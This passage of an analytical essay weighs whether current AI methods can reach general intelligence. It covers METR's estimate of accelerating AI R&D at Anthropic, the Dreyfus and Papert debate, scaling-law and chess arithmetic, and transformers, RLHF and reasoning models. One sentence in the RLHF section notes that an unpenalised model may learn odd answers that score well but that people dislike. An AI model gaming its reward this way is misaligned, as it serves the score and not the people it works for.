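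Of the three studies by companies and evaluators, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect on progress itself. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

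Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimated acceleration also varies with the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

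Part of the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without them, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest line of models, with no lasting change in pace. The forum user dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits METR's graph quite well. On that reading, progress still accelerated substantially, but some of the acceleration would be due to a larger model.

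A doubling in pace does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and long before agents could do much research. The case that AI caused the 2026 acceleration therefore depends on METR's inside evidence, and Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also withheld the analysis behind this finding. Even people with full access disagreed about the evidence. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, while the company believed they had not.

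If METR's estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that better algorithms normally provide half of all progress and growing compute the other half. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. In the Cobb–Douglas case with equal weights, tripling research output takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, and suggests that the figure may now be about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

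Others put the requirement very differently. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the guess is that researchers working five times as fast would double progress, and a model from the AI Futures Project implies about eight. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the speed-up it was then observing, or about 40 times. Much of this disagreement could be about the elasticity of substitution. With Cotra's even split between algorithms and compute, and equal weights in the production function, doubling progress takes this much labour:

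| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| 2 (compute and labour substitute easily) | 6× |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 9× |
| 0.67 | 42× |
| 0.5 (compute is a bottleneck) | No amount is enough |

METR's finding is therefore some evidence against the most severe bottleneck, although different weights would move the ceiling. A company can also shift chips from other uses to experiments. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts because of METR's finding.

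The benchmarks behind the estimate mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and scores on them can rise whether AI tunes existing methods or invents new ones. More frequent small improvements, each worth less than a factor of two, would be enough to produce the acceleration METR measured. Ng's missing algorithm would have to be a larger advance, more like the transformer, and the public evidence of faster research so far includes no AI invention on that scale.

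## The comparison with a ladder to the moon

People who doubt that current methods will lead to general intelligence often compare rapid progress at some tasks to building taller and taller ladders to reach the moon. The builder gets closer every year but will never get there. Doubters use this comparison, which is much older than deep learning, to defend the argument's third premise, that present techniques will not produce general intelligence however much hardware they get.

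### From trees to ladders

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared progress in AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon. He reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that in most of these fields early success on simple tasks was followed by diminishing returns. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an anthology of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward flying to the moon.

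Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes a version with a monkey in the tree, which Hubert Dreyfus credited to his brother Stuart, an engineer. Hubert thanked Stuart, among others, in 1965, so the image may have been Stuart's from the start.

Mitchell uses the quotation to illustrate the first-step fallacy, which is treating early success at a project as evidence that the same approach will complete it. She credits the term to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, as does *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012). The idea is certainly Bar-Hillel's, but he may not have coined the phrase. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) quotes a long passage from a talk in which he described the fallacy without naming it, and the name appears in Dreyfus's own notes to the book.

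Bar-Hillel argued that getting a computer to do something a little, when it could not do it at all before, is a much smaller step than getting it to do it well. He had seen this in machine translation. In 1960 he wrote that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but that these were the simplest ones and the few that remained were very hard.

Dreyfus thought this was too generous, because Bar-Hillel still assumed that the early programs were progress toward the goal and that researchers had only underestimated the remaining distance. Dreyfus argued that nobody can call something a first step without a reason to believe that more steps like it lead to the goal. He suggested that the programs of the day might be steps in the opposite direction.

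*Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design* includes a similar saying, "Mo's Law", that nobody gets to the moon by climbing successively taller trees. Akin probably added it more than thirty years after Dreyfus's talk, because it is missing from the copy of the list that nygren (1996) posted to an MIT discussion group as *Dave Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design*.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applied the comparison to deep learning in *The New Yorker* in November 2012, replacing the tree with a ladder. He wrote that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had built a better ladder, but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get anyone to the moon. Marcus presented this as a paraphrase of an old parable. But in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he called deep learning a terrific tool for some kinds of problems and said he had given it "some (but not infinite) credit" since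 the 2012 article. In 2024, he wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that the field was still mostly "chasing ladders to the moon".

Brooks's *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020) offers what he considered a more sophisticated version of the ladder story. It compares AI research from 1956 onward to building balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to an engine light and powerful enough to fly an aeroplane. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects today's AI to change the world as much. But he compares human-level intelligence to reaching the moon, which no improvement to aeroplanes will achieve. Wings need air, and there is none in space, so getting there took rockets, which work on different principles.

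### What steady gains leave open

A program's score on a test may rise every year, but to conclude that the same approach will reach general intelligence, we also have to assume that the score can keep rising far enough, that someone can afford to raise it that far, and that a high enough score amounts to general intelligence. The comparison with a ladder is a warning against taking these assumptions for granted.

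Early success can be evidence that an approach will lead to general intelligence, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often dead ends also begin well. Suppose an approach starts with a 20% chance of leading to general intelligence, and every approach that would work produces early successes. If half of the dead ends produce them too, an early success raises the chance to 33%. If all dead ends do, the chance stays at 20%. Dreyfus's survey is best read as evidence that dead ends often begin well.

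The three assumptions can fail separately, so people who use the comparison may mean different things by it. They may mean that the method can improve only up to a point, that it could improve indefinitely but would cost too much, or that it improves the wrong thing.

The clearest example of a ceiling is the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell developed. In June 1963 Rosenblatt announced a machine that would type out any conversation it heard, and he expected to have it working by the autumn. Dreyfus called the enthusiasm for perceptrons "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy". Dreyfus had good evidence, because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT had proved in 1969 that simple perceptrons have strict limits. For instance, a network with only one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, no matter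 how long it trains or how fast the computer is.

Networks with more layers can learn this easily, and deep learning grew out of them. Neural networks now transcribe conversations, about half a century later than Rosenblatt promised. The perceptron was limited, but it was also a first step. Someone who abandoned neural networks because of the proof would have given up on the approach that eventually worked.

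Marcus has made the ceiling argument about deep learning itself, suggesting in *Deep Learning* (2018) that it might be approaching a wall. In Edge's *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* he said that the field had reached a "local maximum", a term from optimisation for a solution that no small change can improve, even though a much better one may exist further away.

To support this version of the comparison, we would need to see performance level off short of the goal while compute, data and network size all keep growing, and preferably a different method do better on the same task. A flat stretch isn't enough, because progress can resume, as it did when the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell sharply in 2026 after barely moving for almost three years.

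In 1965, Dreyfus asked whether progress in AI was like accelerating toward the speed of light, where each further gain is harder than the last, or whether it faced a break, like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. He believed it faced a break. Evidence for increasing difficulty would be a curve that keeps improving at a predictable rate, an estimate of the level that general intelligence requires, and a budget too small to reach that level. Researchers have measured many such curves, but nobody has a good estimate of the required level.

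Marcus's objection to scaling laws is mostly that they measure the wrong thing. The laws published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 are about predicting words, which in his view is not the same as understanding. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that research has narrowed to doing well on particular benchmarks, which is close to Ng's point about narrow AI.

This version predicts that scores will rise on the tests developers target but stay low on unfamiliar ones. The gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3, despite their similar pretraining loss, supports Marcus's doubts about word prediction as a measure of ability. But GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to explain if models have only improved at word prediction and familiar benchmarks.

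### The cost of halving an error

A scaling law of the kind that Gundlach and colleagues fitted makes the cost argument precise:

error = E + A × C^(−α)

Here E is again the error that no amount of training compute C removes, and A × C^(−α) is the reducible error. More compute will eventually be enough if general intelligence requires an error above E, but no amount will be enough if it requires an error below E. In the first case, the compute needed depends on α.

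Suppose we want to halve the reducible error by multiplying compute by k. Then k^(−α) must equal 1/2, so

k = 2^(1/α)

If α is 0.05, for example, k is 2^20, or about a million. Halving the error again takes another factor of a million, so reducing it to a quarter takes about a trillion times the original compute.

Compute has also been growing exponentially, which makes this less hopeless than it sounds. If compute grows fourfold a year, it increases about a million-fold in ten years, because 4^10 = 2^20. If better algorithms add another threefold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and the same increase takes about five and a half years. The next halving takes the same amount of time if the growth continues.

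The wait depends heavily on α. The table compares the illustrative value with the two exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small language models. The figures in its last column apply if spending stays flat and algorithms don't improve, so that compute grows only as fast as price-performance, at 1.49× a year.

| α | Compute needed to halve the reducible error | Years at 4× a year | Years at 12× a year | Years at 1.49× a year |
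|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (illustration) | 1,000,000× | 10 | 5.6 | 35 |
| 0.067 (LSTM) | 31,000× | 7.5 | 4.2 | 26 |
| 0.093 (modern transformer) | 1,700× | 5.4 | 3.0 | 19 |

Halving the error takes one-eighteenth of the resources with the transformer's exponent that it takes with the LSTM's. An error level that looks out of reach with one design may therefore be achievable with another, and an extrapolation from the LSTMs of 2016 would have been far too pessimistic. But as the last column shows, if budgets stop growing before the error is low enough, progress becomes very slow, even though it never reaches a fixed limit.

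It is also unclear how far the error has to fall. On OpenAI's test the loss was 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, a drop of only a sixth. With α at 0.05 and no change of method, such a drop would take about 37 times as much compute if E were zero, and about 9,000 times as much if E were 0.5. OpenAI also changed its methods, so these figures don't estimate the compute it used. But a small fall in error can go with a large gain in ability, and the compute needed for that fall depends on E, which is hard to measure. Without knowing E, or what loss would correspond to general intelligence, nobody can use a scaling law to show that general intelligence would require an unattainable amount of compute.

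### Computer chess

Chess is a useful test of the cost argument because people have measured it for decades. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference d between two players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A January 2018 blog post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years. Over the same period, available computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score 91%.

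The way chess programs search explains much of this. A position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of lines to examine by about 30. A computer a million times faster could look only four moves further, since 30^4 is 810,000. Programs skip most of the hopeless lines, which helps a lot, but each extra move still multiplies the work.

The post uses chess to question whether self-improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion. If designing better machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear gains in its ability to design the next one.

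Yet chess programs, improving at a steady rate, eventually surpassed every human player. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat an early program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon in 35 moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Human skill hardly changed in the meantime, so the programs needed only to keep improving, however much computing each gain took. Diminishing returns are a reason to expect general intelligence to arrive late, but they don't show that a method will fail to reach it.

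Whether the returns diminish depends partly on the scale used to measure progress. In the Elo formula, every 400 points a player gains multiplies their odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so we can't say whether progress toward it is linear or exponential.

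Deep Blue fits the claim that AI was improving the wrong thing. According to American Heritage, most people came to think its victory showed that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation. That was fair, because Deep Blue couldn't do anything else. But this kind of criticism is hard to refute when critics make it only after the machine has won. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) observes that people tend to replace a test of intelligence once a machine passes it, which could be because they want to keep feeling superior or because they understand intelligence better. Critics can avoid suspicion of the first motive by naming their tests in advance.

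### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Papert helped prove the limits of perceptrons, but he was also one of Dreyfus's fiercest critics. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he divided the case against AI into three claims: that AI has a limit somewhere, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do.

Papert answered that all computers and people have limits, so a limit means little to researchers unless someone can say where it is. Dreyfus had tried to locate the limit by separating activities that digital computers could manage, including draughts (checkers), from those they could not, including good chess. Papert found only a difference of degree. The search grows exponentially in both games, but faster in chess, because a chess position has about 30 legal moves and a draughts position about seven.

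Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the programs of the 1950s had failed because their machines were inadequate, he argued, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. He complained that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Papert's argument is close to Moravec's later explanation of why early AI progressed so slowly, and it was correct for chess.

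On stagnation, Papert thought Dreyfus had judged the field by its oldest papers and misunderstood how engineering matures. Aviation pioneers built whole aeroplanes and flew them. By the 1960s a specialist might spend a career on one problem in metallurgy and be unable to build an aeroplane, which an outsider could mistake for a lack of progress.

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While a later paper of his was in press, he played a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT and lost badly. Papert argued that this left Dreyfus with two options. He could say that Greenblatt's program was not a significant advance because it was not a world champion. But then the limit he proposed lay beyond what most people can do, and researchers who hoped only for ordinary human ability were not deluded. Or he could admit that the program was significant, in which case his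 way of finding the limit had failed.

Dreyfus replied that his sentence had correctly described the programs of 1965 and was not a prediction. That is true of the sentence, but he concluded in the same paper that "the boundary is near", which was a claim about the future.

Papert proposed replacing the single limit with four kinds of barrier. Turing barriers are things that no finite machine can do. Theory barriers come from what researchers do not yet know, economic barriers from a shortage of money, and people barriers from a shortage of talent. His example of an economic barrier was the machine for reading print. Dreyfus had noted that nobody had a versatile print reader, while the moon project was well under way. Papert pointed out that a print reader had to be cheaper than a human typist, whereas the moon project had no such competitor and about 10,000 times the research budget.

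These distinctions are more useful than the ladder comparison because each barrier calls for a different response. More money can't overcome a Turing barrier, but it may be enough to overcome an economic one. If Ng is right that AI needs new algorithms, general intelligence faces a theory barrier.

Later events proved neither man fully right. Dreyfus was wrong that significant progress in chess and in understanding ordinary language would need a completely different kind of computer, since digital computers now do both. He was closer to right about methods. The two problems looked much alike in 1965, but the approach of the 1950s was good enough only for chess. Deep Blue won with a much faster version of the search that early programs had used, while programs that translated by hand-written grammar rules and dictionaries never became very good. Developers had to replace them with systems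 that learn from examples.

### Whether the comparison assumes its conclusion

More generally, calling deep learning a ladder to the moon assumes what is in dispute. We know how far away the moon is and why a ladder will not reach it, but not how far away general intelligence is or what it requires. Brooks acknowledges that he held his beliefs first and found the analogy afterwards, though he thinks it captures the reason for his unease.

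Brooks builds the unknown distance into the analogy. For a planet of a given density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter. If the Earth were twice as wide, chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit, and at four times the width they might never be enough. Two hundred years ago nobody could have said whether such rockets would reach the moon, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the Earth's gravity. Brooks thinks we are equally ignorant about intelligence.

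This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says current methods are sure to succeed. It doesn't support his other claim, that we surely know winged aircraft will not reach the moon, because if we don't know what general intelligence requires, we don't know that deep learning lacks it.

Dreyfus would place the burden of proof on the optimists. He complained that AI researchers demanded proof that success was impossible, and observed that an alchemist could have demanded the same. Alchemists had early successes too, and nobody could prove to them that lead would never turn into gold. Physicists eventually made gold from lead by altering the atomic nucleus, after science had abandoned the alchemists' methods. So even if machines reach general intelligence, the people who doubted a particular method may have been right about it.

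Asking optimists for evidence is reasonable, and it's a good reply to anyone who treats progress alone as a guarantee of general intelligence. But the claim that deep learning will not reach general intelligence is also a prediction that needs evidence.

The comparison also gives no way to tell in advance which methods are ladders. In 1965 it would have applied equally well to chess search and to rule-based translation. Defenders can answer that they identify ladders by looking at how a method works. Brooks can tell that aeroplanes will not reach the moon without waiting for one to fail, because wings need air. Dreyfus tried to give a similar explanation for AI by describing forms of human thought that he believed no digital program could reproduce, and Marcus does so by listing abilities that he thinks deep learning lacks. This is the best defence available, because such explanations make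 predictions that a system's performance can disprove. However, the argument then rests on the explanation, and the ladder only illustrates it.

Another objection, from a reader's comment on Brooks's post, is that the space between the Earth and the moon is empty, whereas there may be many useful and interesting systems between today's AI and human-level intelligence. The reader preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. People once believed that making the substances of living things required a vital force, but chemists learned to make more and more of them. The reader also saw a risk that useful intermediate results might encourage people to keep building ladders.

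Intermediate results can also help with the next method. Dreyfus acknowledged that the alchemists left behind ovens and crucibles, and that AI researchers had produced better tools for writing and correcting programs. He treated these as by-products of a failed search, while Papert counted the same kind of tools as a source of progress. The disagreement matters more now that AI agents write code and run experiments. Unlike a taller ladder, which can't help design a rocket, a better AI system may help find the method that replaces its own, even if there is a limit to what its own method can achieve.

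## Which methods count as current techniques

In 2015, most commercially useful AI systems learned a single task from labelled examples. By 2026, developers were training leading models to predict text, training them further on human judgements and on problems with checkable answers, and then giving them software tools and running many copies together. Ng has doubted throughout this period that current techniques will lead to general intelligence, but the techniques that count as current have changed. His 2015 claim could still be true even if the systems of 2026 turned out to be generally intelligent, because he allowed for new ideas and developers have since added several.

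The claim that current techniques will not suffice can mean at least three things:

| What "current techniques" covers | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|
| The exact methods of a given date, at the scale people then used them | A system that existed at that date turns out to be generally intelligent |
| Those methods with more compute, more data and larger networks | Developers reach general intelligence by scaling alone |
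| Any system built on trained neural networks | Any such system reaches general intelligence, however new its design or training |

If "current techniques" means today's methods at today's scale, the claim is about the present. It is true as long as nobody has built a generally intelligent system, so the only people who dispute it are those who think AGI has arrived, as Huang does.

Ng told TIME in 2023 that AGI would not come if larger transformers were "the only recipe". This claim about scaling alone is hard to test because developers usually change their methods when they scale up. If a larger model with a new training method became generally intelligent, nobody could say whether scale alone would have been enough.

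Evidence that scaling falls short does not establish the much bolder claim that no neural network can lead to AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges AI methods as an evolutionary tree and discusses how far back the branch leading to AGI will split from the one leading to chatbots. Two well-known critics of language models differ on this. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes LeCun's alternative, a system that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it instead of predicting tokens. That system would still be a trained neural network, so if it led to AGI, it would refute the bolder claim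 even though LeCun would be right about language models.

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* instead counts every known technique as current, so long as reaching human-level AI takes no "qualitatively new ideas", a phrase from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. This definition allows developers to combine and improve existing methods, which is closer to what they do in practice. But people disagree about which ideas are qualitatively new.

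srconstantin (2017), in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, set a high standard. Neural networks and backpropagation, the procedure for working out how each weight affects the error, counted as major advances. New network designs such as the LSTM were minor ones. Astral Codex Ten lists six landmarks on the road to modern language models, and three of them came after Ng's 2015 interview: the transformer, training on human feedback, and step-by-step reasoning.

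### Attention and the transformer

Before translating a sentence, early neural translation programs compressed the whole of it into a running summary, as an LSTM does, and they did badly on long sentences. Attention gives the network access to every word of the original while it writes the translation.

Google's transformer of 2017 relies on attention throughout. For each token, a layer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j that it can use, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

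weight of j for i = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ e^(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here qᵢ·kⱼ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, d is the length of each list, and the sum runs over all the available tokens. The layer then multiplies each value v by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the total on.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the comparison for the word "it" might give 2 for "trophy" and 0 for "suitcase" after dividing by √d. Ignoring the other words, the attention weights would be 88% and 12%, so the network would mostly combine "it" with information about the trophy. The network learns this weighting without anyone programming it, as training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values.

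Attention connects distant parts of a text directly. The transformer also trains in parallel and needs much less compute than the LSTM. These advantages together made today's language models practical.

The transformer had major effects, but it is a minor advance by srconstantin's standard, because it is a new network design that learns by the same kind of weight adjustment as the networks of 2015. It is also not the change Ng was asking for in 2015, since his complaint was about the learning algorithm, which the transformer did not change. But we might not recognise a missing idea if we saw it. Researchers had published attention for translation, the mechanism the transformer is built on, in September 2014, five months before Ng complained about translation programs.

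### Pretraining on unlabelled text

For language, pretraining removed the shortage of labelled data that Ng had named in 2016 as the limit on supervised learning.

Pretrained language models also changed how people build applications. In *The Near Future of AI*, a talk at Stanford, Ng (2023) gave the example of a program that decides whether a restaurant review is positive. Collecting labelled reviews might once have taken a month, training the model a few months, and deploying it a few more. With a pretrained language model, a developer could describe the task in minutes or hours and have the system running within days. Ng wrote a working version in front of the audience.

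Those who see pretraining as a refinement can point out that the network still learns to match inputs to correct answers, and that researchers had trained neural networks to predict words long before 2015. Researchers later discovered that one network, trained on enough text, could do many tasks it had not been trained for.

That discovery is very close to the breakthrough in unsupervised learning that Ng had hoped for. Of all the additions since 2015, pretraining is the strongest candidate for one of his missing ideas. But it did not address his complaint that machines need too many examples, since language models train on far more text than the translation programs did.

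*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that pretraining might also create a ceiling, because a system that starts from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture, so the strongest version of this worry, that such systems can only repeat what people already know, seems wrong. But VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. A new proof also does not necessarily require a new concept.

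### Training on human preferences

A model that has only been pretrained continues a text plausibly, which is different from doing what the user wants. For example, it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions.

Developers deal with this in stages. They usually begin by training the model on good answers that people have written. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

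probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This has the same form as the chess Elo formula. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to produce odd answers that score well but that people would dislike.

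Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned text predictors into usable chatbots. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The method needs many human evaluators. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, calls their cost a major bottleneck.

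RLHF has the weakest claim to be a significantly different algorithm. It mostly makes existing abilities easier to use, and its reward can only be as good as the human judgements behind it. Astral Codex Ten reasonably includes it among the landmarks anyway, because RLHF gave language models an objective other than predicting text. Once developers could train models on such an objective, they could replace the reward model with a different source of reward.

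### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Some problems have answers that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, the training program then computes

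advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

for each attempt. It makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds four times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

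The model can learn to reason without being shown how. If writing out more steps or checking for mistakes leads to more right answers, training reinforces that behavior. DeepSeek applied the method to a pretrained model without first giving it human examples of reasoning. During training, the model's score on a US mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its solutions grew much longer.

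At the same Stanford talk, on 25 October 2023, a student asked Ng about generalist agents like Gato, a DeepMind network that could play video games and control a robot arm. Ng, whose doctorate had focused partly on reinforcement learning, said he was "not convinced that reinforcement learning is near a breakthrough moment", at least for the next few years. Less than eleven months later, OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

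Ng's remark was about robots, and he noted that developers already used reinforcement learning to train language models. Text on the internet resembles the text in a user's documents, but every robot is different, so he did not see how to collect enough experience to scale up data and compute in the same way.

The breakthrough came in the area Ng had set aside, and his reason for setting it aside helps explain why. A language model can generate millions of attempts at a mathematics problem and have them checked easily, whereas a robot's attempts are slow and can break things. Ng was closer to right about robots. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 LeCun, who had left Meta to found his own company, was still citing the absence of domestic robots as a sign that language models don't deal with the real world.

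There are good reasons to call this method a new combination of known techniques rather than a significantly different algorithm. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and AlphaGo had already combined it with neural networks before 2017. The method also depends heavily on pretraining. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so it can only build on things it sometimes gets right. But the method let developers use additional compute for practice and for longer reasoning on each question, as well as for larger networks and more text. A forecast that considered only larger pretrained models would have missed most of the gain between GPT-4o and o3.

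Reasoning models probably still use methods that were current in 2019, as AI Impacts defines them, but they don't fit Ng's 2023 description of current methods because they are more than scaled-up transformers. His prediction that AGI would need additional breakthroughs could therefore prove right even if some of those breakthroughs have already happened.

### Tools, memory and teams of agents

A language model on its own only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request, such as a web search or a few lines of Python, in a fixed format. Ordinary software around the model, often called scaffolding, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model can then make another request, and this loop turns it into an agent. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a November 2025 article from *Nature*, describes an early example, the Program-Aided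 Language model, which translates a problem into Python, runs the code and puts the result back into words.

Memory can work in the same way. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffolding saves notes and returns them when needed. This can make a big difference without changing the network's weights, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Developers can also run many copies of a model as a team, in which agents divide up a task and exchange results. Even without dividing the work, numbers help when a program can check the answer. If each agent has an independent chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of n agents solves it is

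1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 agents succeeds. If each agent's chance is zero, adding more agents doesn't help. Adding agents also helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do.

Publications from 2026 disagree about whether scaffolding counts as scaling or as a new technique. *From AGI to ASI* includes it in today's paradigm, along with pretraining, later training and extra compute when answering, and would count only a sharp departure from that package as a paradigm shift. A RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, drafted mostly by language models under human direction, likewise groups tools and step-by-step reasoning with the view that current architectures will be enough. *Position* (2026) instead treats agentic systems as an alternative to scaling a single model.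 It opposes the view that scaling data, compute and network size can produce a broadly capable agent, and quotes DeepMind's 2022 paper on Gato as an example of that view.

If an agent with tools and memory became generally intelligent next year, the first two works could call it a success for current methods, while *Position* could call it proof that scaling one model was not enough.

Tools also complicate the claim about neural networks. Python works by explicit, symbolic rules, so an agent that writes and runs it already combines a neural network with the kind of symbolic system Marcus has long recommended. He told *Nature* that the long argument over such hybrids is being settled in his favour. Sutton disagreed, saying that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." Today's agents give both of them some support, because people wrote the rules the tools follow, but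 the model learned when and how to use the tools. A claim about neural networks *alone* is therefore quite different from one about systems built on them, and few leading systems in 2026 would test the first claim.

Some hybrids rely much more heavily on rules. The researcher Jiayuan Mao used a neural network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about their arrangement. According to Scientific American, Mao says a purely neural system would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many. With 1% of the examples, the hybrid reaches 92%. This is the kind of large reduction in training examples that Ng wanted in 2015, though on a task where people could write down the relevant relationships in advance.

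### The AAAI survey

The panel's report includes the survey most often cited against scaling, in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. According to AAAI, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and 53% were in North America. About a fifth were students, so it is an exaggeration to call the respondents leading researchers, as some accounts do. Academics may know less than company researchers about unpublished methods, though they have less financial interest in the answer.

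The 76% may also represent far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with physical bodies. If a share in that range answered the AGI questions, about 110 to 200 people gave the sceptical answers.

The question's wording matters more than the sample. The question was about scaling, so a researcher who expected AGI within three years, from larger models plus one new training method, could honestly have answered "very unlikely". The result supports Ng's 2023 statement about transformers, but it doesn't show that most respondents thought AGI was far off or that deep learning couldn't lead to it.

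Press reports often narrowed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* treated it as a question about scaling up large language models, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* did the same in its headline. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's statement that "just scaling up" language models will not reach human level. The question's wording, "current AI approaches", covers more than language models, so the sceptics were ruling out more than these reports suggest.

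It is also unclear which methods respondents counted as "current". The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as reasoning models were being released. Some respondents may have been thinking of o1 and others of the chatbots of 2023.

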